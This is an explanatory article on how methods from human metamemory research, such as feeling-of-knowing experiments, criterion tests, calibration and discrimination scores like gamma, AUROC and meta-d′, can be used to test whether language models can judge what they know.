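# Human metamemory research as a guide to testing whether language models know what they know

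## What metamemory is and why it is compared with language models

On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, only the first contestant to press the buzzer may answer. A contestant who waits for the answer to come to mind will often be too slow, so she presses as soon as she senses that she knows it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, compare this decision with one that psychologists can time in the laboratory. People who read a general-knowledge question can judge fairly accurately whether they could recall the answer, and they make this judgment faster than they can recall the answer itself.

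Metamemory is the ability to monitor what one's own memory holds and to use the result to control what one does. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) cite early experiments by Hart (1965), on people who could not recall an answer, and by Arbuckle and Cuddy (1969), on people who were still learning. By 1970 the memory researchers Tulving and Madigan argued that real progress in their field depended on understanding how people can estimate their chances of remembering something.

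The comparison with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has a practical origin. These programs produce a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not their training supplied the fact. A signal of whether an answer is likely to be right could be used to decide when to answer, when to look something up and when to pass the question to a stronger model. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) have these uses in mind in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. Researchers can test for such a signal as they test human metamemory, by asking for a judgement of what the model knows, testing that knowledge and comparing the two. Psychologists have spent about sixty years learning how this comparison can mislead.

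### The kinds of judgement

Nelson and Narens sort metamemory judgements by when a person makes them. An ease-of-learning judgement is a prediction, made before study, of which items will be hard to learn. A judgement of learning is made during or after study, as when a student who can recall a foreign word now estimates whether she will still recall it in Friday's exam. A feeling of knowing is a judgement that she knows an answer she has not recalled, or would recognise it if she saw it. A confidence judgement is about an answer she has already given.

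The tip-of-the-tongue state is closely related to the feeling of knowing. Koriat and Helstrup (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, point out that a person in this state cannot produce a word yet has a strong feeling of knowing it, two features that seem inconsistent. The person can sometimes also sense that the word is about to come to mind.

To check the accuracy of these judgements, an experimenter needs a criterion test, which is the later memory test that the judgement is supposed to predict. Confidence is the exception because it concerns an answer already given, which the experimenter only has to mark.

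Ease-of-learning judgements, judgements of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another, so one cannot be substituted for another. Nelson and Narens conclude that they may monitor somewhat different aspects of memory. Even a confidence rating may not show what a person thinks. Suppose two answers seem plausible to her and the experimenter accepts only one. She may report low confidence in the answer she gives because the other might be right. If the experimenter then tells her she was wrong, she may report a high feeling of knowing for the same question because she now thinks the other answer must be correct.

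### Monitoring and control

Most researchers have adopted the framework from the same 1990 paper, in which Nelson and Narens divide mental activity into two levels. Learning and recall take place at the object level, and the meta level holds a working model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring passes information up from the object level, and control passes down instructions that can start, continue or stop an activity. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

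One question shows the two at work. Someone asks a woman for the capital of Finland.

1. Before any answer comes, she has a quick preliminary feeling of knowing. If it is low, she says "I don't know" at once and never begins a search.
2. If it is high, she begins to search. Nelson and Narens take the search itself to be automatic. What she controls is the cues that set it off: she might run through the alphabet for a first letter, or think back to the last time she used the name.
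3. If nothing comes, she weighs the time and effort of going on against the reward for an answer, and checks whether she still feels that she knows it. When either falls too low she gives up. People with a stronger feeling of knowing search for longer before they do.
4. If a candidate comes, say Helsinki, she compares her confidence in it with a threshold. Above the threshold, she says it. Below, she keeps looking, and if nothing better turns up she may lower the threshold and offer the first candidate after all.

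People's threshold for giving an answer can shift while their memory stays the same. In studies that Nelson and Narens review, marijuana made people give more wrong answers without changing how many they got right. The drug had made them more willing to answer, and an experimenter who counted only errors would have mistaken this for memory loss.

Monitoring and control are separate, so either can fail alone. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models built on this framework, distinguishes a system that detects its likely errors but does not change its behavior from one that applies a blanket policy, such as declining often, without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A second adaptation, *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), connects monitoring to control through a separately learned rule outside the model. The researchers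 ask the model to report a feeling of knowing before it attempts a problem, and the rule acts on the reply. They offer this as a practical translation of the framework and do not claim that it models human retrieval.

Nelson and Narens also treated what people say about their own minds as behaviour to check against performance and then explain. They put themselves in the position of a student of optics, who examines a telescope to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts, rather than an astronomer, who looks through it and trusts the view. The same approach suits language models because a tester can study a model's reports without first deciding whether there is any inner experience behind them.

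### Direct access or inference

People who cannot recall a name can still judge whether they know it, which is puzzling because they have no answer to inspect. Hart proposed that memory includes a monitor that directly detects whether an item is stored. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. A parallel theory holds that learners directly detect the strength of the memory trace, the record that study leaves, and stop studying once it is strong enough. Direct access of this kind would explain why people's judgements are accurate, but their errors would still need explaining.

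The rival view is that people have no special access to what they fail to retrieve, so they infer whether they know it from other evidence. Some of this inference is deliberate, as when a woman remembers once using the name she can't recall and concludes that it must still be in her memory. At other times she is aware only of a feeling, which mental shortcuts produce unconsciously from cues such as the familiarity of the question (cue familiarity) or the amount that comes to mind when she searches (accessibility). Koriat and Helstrup describe the more recent theories as inferential.

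People might judge what they know by reading their memory directly or by inferring it from cues. Either process can produce a correct judgement, so accuracy alone cannot show which one is at work. An experimenter can test this by changing a cue while leaving the knowledge unchanged. The judgement should change if it is inferred from that cue and stay the same if it is read directly from memory.

### Getting a self-assessment from a language model

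A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text. A trained model given the words "The capital of Finland is" assigns a high probability to "Helsinki". The fact is stored in the weights that produce this result, rather than in a table that someone filled in.

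Researchers can partly trace where in a language model the judgement "can I answer this?" forms. The model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its internal state, to the next. Earlier work cited by Fu and colleagues places factual associations mainly in the middle layers, around a third of the way up. Fu and colleagues scrambled the subject of a question, then restored the internal states one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the model's yes-or-no judgement. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the judgement recovered best about two-thirds of the way up. This is consistent with a judgement that comes after the model retrieves the fact and draws on that retrieval, though they caution that it does not prove a separate, human-like mechanism.

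The simplest way to get a self-assessment from a language model is to ask it to state its confidence, for instance as a percentage. This stated confidence is the closest equivalent to the self-reports psychologists collect from people.

Another way is to put a yes-or-no question, such as "Can you answer this question correctly?", and to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the two replies instead of the reply itself. Fu and colleagues compute the score as

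J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with the remainder spread over other tokens, J is 0.75.

The remaining way is to examine the model's internal states rather than its output. Researchers record these states as the model reads many questions and mark each question by whether the model answers it correctly. They then train a classifier, a small separate program, to predict the mark from the state. If the classifier succeeds, the states carry information about whether the model will answer correctly, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

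These methods can give different results for the same model. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. They see this as a gap between what a model represents internally and what it expresses. Stated confidence is also coarse. When one researcher asked leading models for confidence from 0 to 100, more than three-quarters of the replies fell on three values.

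### From the first experiments to the current reviews

Most of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic of models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. One of its measures, P(True), resembles confidence in a given answer. The model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question with its own answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities tended to be near 50% and were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match the share of answers that were right. Adding examples improved calibration. On tasks with short answers, showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped.

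Their other measure, P(IK), for "I know", is taken before the model answers, so it resembles a feeling of knowing. The researchers sampled 30 answers from the model for each trivia question and counted the correct ones. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output and trained the whole network to predict the label from the question alone. They also tried training the model to state a percentage in words, but dropped that version because it brought no major gain in early trials.

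On new trivia questions the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. This figure is the chance that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher score than one it usually gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. With no further training, the same model scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on completing passages from stories, and its probabilities on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low. Kadavath and colleagues themselves raised the main doubt about P(IK), which is that the model might have learned how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer that question itself.

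Later reviews report mixed results. Steyvers and Peters attribute part of the conflict between studies to differences in method. They find that people and models both tend to be overconfident, and that on the same tasks their confidence can indicate about equally well whether an answer is correct. They also see a difference in kind, because theories of human confidence usually assume a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the mental state that produced the answer. A language model may not form one unless a prompt calls for it.

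*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) covers far more studies and concludes that language models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition", partly because they are systematically overconfident and make poor decisions about where to spend effort. It has little evidence on memory in particular, mainly experiments in which GPT models largely failed at judgements of learning, and it leaves open whether newer models would also fail. That caution is sensible because, in another study it cites, GPT-5 could describe how it reached its decisions about as well as people can, an ability that researchers had not seen in the earlier GPT-4o.

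Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. They require that a model's report depend on internal states that nobody could reconstruct from the question alone, and that it come from a representation *of* those states. They find the current evidence insufficient for either requirement. They are questioning the claim that a model has a dedicated capacity to inspect itself, which is close to Hart's monitor, and they grant that an inferential kind of self-knowledge is easier to attain. If the inferential theories of human metamemory are right, people's feeling of knowing might not meet the stricter standard either. To compare people and models fairly, researchers therefore have to ask which cues each relies on, as well as whether the model has "real" access to its internal states.

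### Where the two answerers differ

People often remember learning or using a piece of information, and they can reason from that memory. They can also reason from the lack of one. Nelson and Narens suggest that a very fast "no" may rest on the belief that one has never met the information. Training changes a language model's weights but leaves no record of having read a certain page on a certain day. The model therefore lacks this human cue, except for material in the current prompt. If a model writes that it remembers reading about Finland, it cannot be recalling an episode.

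A model's weights also stay fixed while people use it. Facts in the weights don't fade between the judgement and the test, so a judgement of learning, which is partly a forecast of forgetting, has no obvious counterpart for them. The context does change, and Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) rose when they placed a relevant source document before the question. When developers alter the weights to add knowledge, the model's self-assessment can become less accurate. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but in six of them the yes-or-no judgement became worse at identifying which questions the model would get right. In the worst case, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while the judgement's AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely better than chance. Separate training on the judgement reversed the decline. Because training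 can change the judgement in these ways, a test result holds only for the version of the model that was tested.

The last difference is that models learn to talk about memory from text in which people constantly say that they are sure, that they have forgotten, or that a name is on the tip of their tongue. A model can use these phrases appropriately without any of the processes that lead people to use them. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes the general point that similar reports can create the appearance of similar mechanisms. In later training, people who rate answers also tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty, and Steyvers and Peters suspect that this is one reason models seldom express any. Stated confidence is the measure most easily distorted by both effects. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers does not depend on the model's choice of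 words, but it can still succeed by learning which questions are hard for everyone.

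## Asking for the judgement and choosing the test it must predict

The usual procedure for testing a feeling of knowing comes from Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965). It has three steps.

1. A person tries to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?"
2. For each question she failed, she predicts whether she would recognise the correct answer.
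3. She takes a multiple-choice test on those questions. For the planet question the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. The experimenter then compares her choices with her predictions.

Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found the predictions relatively accurate in both. Dozens of later experiments used the same steps or a variation. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the standard result as reliably better than chance but far from perfect.

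Feeling-of-knowing judgements usually predict recognition only modestly. In Schacter (1983), *Feeling of Knowing in Episodic Memory*, 16 students studied 72 pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word of each pair from the first. They said whether they would recognise the second word, then tried to pick it from six options. For the half of the pairs tested the same day, they recognised 66% of the unrecalled words they had said they would recognise and 52% of those they had said they would not. For the other half, tested a week later, the figures were 44% and 32%. Guessing would have produced about 17%, so the students could recognise many words they thought they would not.

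### Why only the failures count

A person who has just recalled "Jupiter" will almost certainly pick Jupiter from a list. Her judgement about that question is confidence in an answer she already has, so it doesn't show whether she can monitor what she fails to retrieve. Among the questions whose answers she couldn't recall, she may still recognise some of the answers, and the experimenter wants to know whether her judgements predict which ones.

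Including questions whose answers people already recalled can make a worthless judgement look good. Suppose someone recalls 60 of 100 answers, says yes to all 60, and gets them all right on the multiple-choice test. She says yes to a random half of the other 40 and gets half of them right on the test, whether she said yes or no. Across all 100 questions, she is right on 70 of the 80 she said yes to (88%) and 10 of the 20 she said no to (50%). Among the 40 she couldn't recall, both figures are 50%.

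Asking a language model about every question in a set differs from Hart's procedure, which asked people only about questions they had failed to answer. Kadavath and colleagues scored P(IK) on all their trivia questions, including those the model could answer, so their AUROC of 0.864 is not comparable with human results on failed questions.

The remedy is to collect judgements on every question and analyse the failures separately. Schacter did this because asking only about the failures would have revealed to the students which of their recalled answers were wrong.

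### Separate contexts and a rule for "knows"

A model's context is the text it can take into account when it replies. If the context already includes the model's answer when the tester asks for a judgement, the judgement becomes confidence in that answer. To get a prediction, the tester has to ask for the judgement in a fresh context that contains only the question.

Asking for the judgement in a fresh context makes the test less like Hart's experiments, in which people had just searched their memories and failed. The model has made no attempt, so its judgement is closer to the quick preliminary feeling of knowing that comes before a search. A tester can run a second condition in which the failed attempt stays in the context and see whether the judgements change. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, raise a further problem because they may work out the answer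 when asked only whether they could.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. Greedy decoding generates text by always taking the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a model gives the right answer in 6 of 30 samples and the same wrong answer in most of the others, greedy decoding would probably produce the wrong answer. A rule that requires at least half the samples to be right would also count the question as a failure, but a rule that accepts a single right answer would count it as known.

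The lenient rule resembles giving a person many more chances to recall. It also makes a lucky success more likely. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, 30 independent guesses will include at least one right answer 79% of the time. The rule determines which questions enter the analysis, so the tester should choose it before looking at the judgements.

### Recognition and its alternatives

Recognition is the most common criterion test because it can detect knowledge that is too weak for recall. But people can pick the right option without knowing it, by ruling out the others or by guessing. In the first experiment by Nelson and colleagues, 32 students got 49% of four-option questions right. Assuming they guessed blindly whenever they didn't recognise the answer, they recognised about 32% and guessed another 17% correctly. The wrong options can also be harder to reject for some questions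 than for others, which adds noise. Nelson and colleagues expected judgements to be more accurate with eight options than with four because fewer guesses would succeed.

A model can take the same multiple-choice test, and the same problems apply. The tester should also shuffle the options so that the model's preference for one position is not mistaken for knowledge.

Another criterion is later recall, in which people try the question again without answer options. However, they recall few answers this way. Nelson and colleagues measured later recall indirectly, using questions whose answers they never showed. On a second attempt, people recalled the answers to 38% of the questions for which their feeling of knowing was highest and 3% of those for which it was lowest.

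Nelson and colleagues also tried two criterion tests that show people the answer:

- In perceptual identification, the answer flashed on a screen for about 27 thousandths of a second. Each further flash lasted about 4 thousandths longer, until the person could read the word or had seen ten flashes. People who already have some memory of an answer should need fewer flashes.
- In relearning, people saw a missed question for five seconds and then, after a short signal, its answer alone for one second. They then counted backwards by threes for 30 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing. After going through all 12 questions they tried to recall the answers.

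Nelson and colleagues scored the judgements with gamma, a correlation that is 0 when judgements are unrelated to the test and 1 when they order the questions perfectly. In the first experiment, gamma was 0.29 for recognition and 0.16 for perceptual identification, where needing fewer flashes counted as better performance. In the second, with different people in each group, it was 0.28 for recognition and 0.34 for relearning. Neither difference was statistically significant. They calculated that they would have needed 455 people per group to confirm a difference as small as the one in the second experiment.

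Perceptual identification and relearning both avoid lucky picks from a list, but each is affected by something other than prior knowledge. People differ in how long they need to read a flashed word, so the experimenters had to set the timing for each person. Relearning also depends on how easy the answer is to learn. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of relearning would be to train a copy briefly on the missed answers and see which ones it learns. Training can change a model's judgements, so the tester would have to collect them first. Perceptual identification has no close equivalent, because a word can't be flashed briefly to a model that works on text.

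Judgements that predict performance well on one test may not do so on another. Across students, how well judgements predicted recognition was almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted perceptual identification (the correlation was −0.06). Each student had only nine questions per test, so noise could explain this. The two tests may also draw on different parts of what a person remembers.

The choice of questions also affects the score. In an earlier experiment that Nelson and colleagues cite, people's judgements did not predict recognition at all for items they had studied until they recalled them once. For items they had studied until they recalled them four times, the correlation was 0.40. A low score can therefore occur because people know all the items about equally poorly, rather than because they are poor at judging what they know.

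### Matching the wording to the test

In both experiments by Nelson and colleagues, people judged which answers they were most likely to recognise, even when the test was relearning or perceptual identification. This mismatch could make their judgements look less accurate. Widner and Smith (1996), in *Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments from the Subject's Perspective*, point out that Hart's definition of the feeling of knowing combined two criteria, one of them a feeling that the information is known. They also studied how people interpret such definitions.

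In some recent experiments, the question specifies the test that the judgement must predict. In *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, students rated from 0 to 100 whether they knew an answer well enough to pick it from several choices later. A tester should be equally specific with a model. The reply to "Can you answer this question?" is a prediction of recall, so a multiple-choice test is a poor check on it.

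A model can be far better at recognition than at recall. *Memory GAPS* (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a memory test devised by Tulving. When the cue was the studied word itself, the model recognised it perfectly but failed completely at immediate recall. A prediction that the model would remember the word would therefore have been right for recognition and wrong for recall. This was one small, early model, so larger models may not show the same gap.

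### Wrong answers and missing answers

When people fail to recall an answer, they either give none (an omission error) or give a wrong one (a commission error). After a commission error, a person may report a high feeling of knowing because she believes she has already answered correctly. The students in Schacter's study gave a wrong word for only 10% to 15% of the items they failed, but they denied a feeling of knowing for just 9% to 17% of those wrong answers. Nelson and colleagues tried to prevent this mistake by telling people that they had either skipped or missed every question they were about to judge.

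A stronger feeling of knowing went with a longer search only after omissions. After commission errors, the link was absent or slightly reversed. When Nelson and colleagues never showed people the answer to a question, people later produced it for 29% of commission errors but only 5% of omissions. Some had probably thought of two answers at the start, given the wrong one, and then tried the other.

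Language models usually give some answer, so most of their failures are commission errors (wrong answers), while many of the human results concern omissions (no answer). Allowing the model to reply "I don't know" creates omissions, but then how readily it answers affects which questions fall into each group. The tester should report the two groups separately. For wrong answers, it also helps to check whether the right one appears among the model's other sampled answers to the same question.

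### Yes or no, a scale, or a ranking

A yes-or-no judgement is easy to understand, but it depends on how sure a person has to be before she says yes. The students in Schacter's experiment said yes to 57% of unrecalled words on the day of study and 42% a week later. The gap in recognition between the words they said yes to and the words they said no to hardly changed, from 14 percentage points to 12. An experimenter who counted only the yes replies would have seen a large change in the judgements and missed that they were about as accurate as before.

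A rating scale captures degrees of certainty only if people or models use more than a few of its values. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro rarely rated their confidence below 8 on 237 exam questions. GPT-4o gave a rating of 8 or higher to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro did so for 204 of 205 right answers and 30 of 32 wrong ones. A user who trusted answers rated 8 or higher would have accepted nearly every error.

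Nelson and colleagues avoided both problems by having people compare questions. In the relearning experiment, each person saw every pair of her 12 missed questions (66 pairs) and chose the question in each pair whose answer she thought she was more likely to recognise. The number of times she chose a question gave its rank. Comparing questions forces people to distinguish between them and removes differences in how people use a scale. But the ranking can't show how much people think they know overall, because a person who expects to recognise every answer and one who expects to recognise none could produce the same ranking.

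Comparisons have their own bias, because the order of the questions can affect the choice. When people saw a pair again, they changed their choice 13% of the time if the order was the same and 21% if it was reversed, partly because some tended to choose the upper question. A tester who uses comparisons with a model should therefore present each pair in both orders. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can also get degrees of certainty by reading the probability of "yes" instead of the reply.

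### Before or after the answer

A prediction made before the answer tests what a person can sense about her memory, but it can fail because she misjudges how hard the test will be. Confidence rated after the answer avoids that problem, but she can base it on how plausible the answer looks. The two judgements are related. In *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity of Confidence Evaluation*, people who could not recall an answer reported their feeling of knowing, chose between two options and then rated their confidence. Their confidence separated right choices from wrong ones better when they had reported a strong feeling of knowing or a tip-of-the-tongue state.

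*Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* reports that people's judgements of learning predict their later memory more accurately when made after a delay than right after study.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of people and chatbots in five studies. In the first, about 50 new people each week for ten weeks, 502 in total, predicted the winners of American football games and then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard did the same once a week. Calibration error is the average distance between the estimated and actual share of correct predictions.

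| | Games predicted correctly | Estimated | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 |

ChatGPT's calibration error was significantly smaller than people's, but this is weak evidence that it monitored its own performance. Its accuracy varied from week to week with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, while its estimates varied by only 2.2. A program that always estimated about two-thirds would have done almost as well. The study also tested forecasting rather than memory, because nobody can know the result of a future game.

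The later studies come closer to metamemory. People and chatbots identified drawings in Pictionary and answered factual questions, estimating their performance before and after each task. For the factual questions, the studies added Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku to ChatGPT and Gemini, Bard's successor. People adjusted their estimates afterwards to reflect how they had done, but the chatbots mostly did not. Comparing only the estimates made beforehand would have missed this difference.

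Cash and colleagues suggest that people can judge their confidence from their experience of the task, such as how easily an answer came, and presume that chatbots lack such cues. Their method cannot show whether chatbots lack them, because they typed the questions into public chatbots and recorded only stated confidence. A model's internal states might have carried information that its stated confidence did not reflect.

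### Whose memory the test measures

Judgements of learning normally concern one's own memory. In *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, Huff and Ulakci (2025) instead asked whether language models could predict what people would remember. They used 45 garden-path sentences, which readers misinterpret at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each followed a sentence that either fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or did not ("Bill likes to play golf").

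Seventy-eight people each read 22 pairs of sentences and rated from 1 to 10 how memorable the second sentence was. They then saw 44 garden-path sentences, half of them new, and said which they had read. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o (the January, April and May 2024 versions, respectively) rated the same pairs, 100 times per pair in each context. The researchers then estimated how strongly each set of ratings predicted people's recognition.

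| Source of the ratings | Slope, fitting context (95% interval) | Slope, unfitting context (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.167 (0.018 to 0.316) | 0.104 (0.005 to 0.202) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.013 (−0.147 to 0.172) | 0.044 (−0.087 to 0.175) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.026 (−0.143 to 0.194) | 0.016 (−0.108 to 0.139) |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248) | 0.027 (−0.090 to 0.143) |

Only the human ratings predicted recognition reliably. Huff and Ulakci conclude that this kind of monitoring is uniquely human, which is more than the results support. Every interval for a GPT model includes the human estimate, so the models may have been no worse than people. The comparison was also unequal, as Huff and Ulakci acknowledge. The people judged themselves and could use what they had noticed while reading, but the models judged strangers. A fairer human comparison would have one group of people predict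 what another would remember, a task that *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* describes as much less studied than self-prediction.

*To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports a similar result on the narrower question. Models that received no examples rated the memorability of words and sentences, and their ratings were essentially uncorrelated with human memory. The researchers suspect that what makes a sentence memorable is not obvious, and note that people are also poor judges of which images are memorable. This again tests a model's knowledge of human memory. To test a model's judgements of its own learning, an experimenter would put the material in its context, ask which items it will later be able to reproduce, and then test it on them.

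## Scoring how well the judgement tracks knowledge

Once a tester has a judgement and a test result for every question, she can score calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of right answers. She can also score discrimination, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is overall.

### Calibration and discrimination

A person can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of someone who answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly, stating 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. She is poorly calibrated because her confidence averages 86%, but she discriminates perfectly, so anyone who knew her habits could accept her 90% answers and reject her 80% ones. A second person who is also right 60%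 of the time, and who states 60% confidence in every answer, is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

The Brier score, a common measure of probability judgements, mixes the two properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

- First person: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.262
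- Second person: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.240

The second person scores better, although his confidence never varies, because the first person's poor calibration hurts her score slightly more than her perfect discrimination helps it.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A simple rule that turns 90% into 100% and 80% into 0% would correct the first person's calibration, but no rule could separate the second person's right answers from the wrong ones. Discrimination is therefore the better test of whether someone can monitor what she knows, though calibration matters when somebody will act on the number.

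### A worked example

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and say for each one whether they know the answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, said "I know" | 56 | 88 |
| Right, said "I don't know" | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong, said "I know" | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong, said "I don't know" | 18 | 1 |
| Judgement agrees with result | 74% | 89% |

Model B scores higher on agreement, but mostly because it gets more questions right. Marking every one of Model B's questions "I know" would match the results 90% of the time, which is more often than Model B's own judgements do.

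To remove this advantage, the tester scores right and wrong answers separately. The hit rate is the share of right answers for which the model said "I know", and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers for which it said "I know". Model A's rates are 56/70 = 0.80 and 12/30 = 0.40. Model B's are 88/90 = 0.98 and 9/10 = 0.90. Model A says "I know" half as often when it is wrong as when it is right, while Model B says it almost as often in both cases.

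In practice, when Model A outputs "I know", the chance that its answer is right rises from 70% to 82%, whereas for Model B it rises only from 90% to 91%.

The two rates also depend on how willing a model is to say "I know". Type-2 d′ ("d-prime") tries to remove this willingness. It comes from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells two things apart. "Type 1" refers to judgements about the world and "type 2" to judgements about one's own answers. The formula is

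d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

- Model A: 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095, or about 1.10
- Model B: 2.010 − 1.282 = 0.728, or about 0.73

The formula assumes that the evidence behind the judgements forms two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If it does, d′ is the distance between their centres and stays the same when a model becomes more willing to say "I know".

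### Comparing pairs of answers

The Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, the usual score in metamemory research, makes no assumption about bell curves. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one. A pair is concordant if the right answer received the higher judgement and discordant if the wrong answer did. Gamma leaves out ties:

gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant).

Model A has 56 × 18 = 1,008 concordant pairs and 14 × 12 = 168 discordant pairs, so its gamma is 0.71. Model B has 88 and 18, so its gamma is 0.66. The models look similar because gamma excludes 794 of Model B's 900 pairs, the ones in which the right and wrong answers received the same judgement.

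AUROC, the score that Kadavath and colleagues used for P(IK), is the share of all these pairs that are concordant, counting each tie as half. Model A scores 0.70. Model B scores 0.54, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. AUROC is short for "area under the ROC curve", and the curve here is a type-2 ROC curve. To draw it from judgements on a scale, the tester treats each level in turn as the threshold for "I know" and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate.

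Gamma's main weakness is that it changes with the threshold. Suppose Model A's threshold for saying "I know" fell to Model B's, while its evidence stayed the same. If the bell-curve assumption holds, its hit rate would rise to 0.98 and its false-alarm rate to 0.82. Its d′ would still be 1.10, but gamma would rise from 0.71 to 0.81. AUROC would fall from 0.70 to 0.58, because a yes-or-no judgement gives only one point on the ROC curve.

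Nelson recommended gamma in 1984 because it avoids the assumptions of signal detection theory. Fleming and Lau cite 2009 simulations by Masson and Rotello showing that two groups can differ in gamma just because one reports high confidence more freely. Fleming and Lau make the same criticism of phi, the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness, and they prefer AUROC.

### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

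All of these scores tend to rise as the task gets easier, even if the person monitors herself no better. In a simple model, a person chooses between two options using evidence that is a number, which varies from trial to trial in a bell curve. The number favours one option when positive and the other when negative, and she is more confident the further it is from zero. Her type-1 d′ measures how well the evidence separates the two options.

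If an observer who uses all her evidence has a type-1 d′ of 1, she chooses correctly 69% of the time and her AUROC is 0.66. If her type-1 d′ is 2, she is right 84% of the time and her AUROC is 0.80. If she reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from zero, her type-2 d′ doubles from 0.65 to 1.30 as her type-1 d′ rises from 1 to 2. She uses all her evidence in both cases, so these differences come entirely from the task.

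In the same example, type-2 d′ also depends partly on her willingness to report high confidence. With a type-1 d′ of 2, moving her threshold for high confidence from 0.5 to 2 standard deviations raises her type-2 d′ from 1.12 to 1.50. This happens because the evidence behind her right and wrong answers does not form the two bell curves of equal width that the formula assumes.

Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to allow for the difficulty of the task. It works in four steps.

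1. The experimenter calculates type-1 d′ from the person's choices.
2. She works out the pattern of confidence that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence, would produce at each possible level of d′.
3. She finds the level whose ideal pattern best matches the person's actual confidence. This is meta-d′.
4. She divides meta-d′ by d′.

A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence is as informative as her choices allow. If her d′ is 2 but her confidence matches that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, her ratio is 0.5.

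Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data from people who made two-choice visual judgements. He compared scores on hard and easy versions of a task. He also recoded the ratings so that people looked more or less confident. The last two columns of the table below give the average change in each score, in standard deviations.

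| Measure | What it is meant to remove | What still affects it | Easier task | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Assumptions about bell curves | Difficulty, confidence level | +2.95 | −0.61 |
| Type-2 d′ | Willingness to say "I know" | Difficulty, and willingness if the bell curves are unequal | not tested | not tested |
| AUROC | Overall confidence level | Difficulty, and confidence level to some extent | +2.29 | +0.51 |
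| Meta-d′ | Overall confidence level | Difficulty, and confidence level to some extent | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| Meta-d′ / d′ | Difficulty as well | Mixed difficulty, and confidence level slightly | −0.18 | +0.27 |

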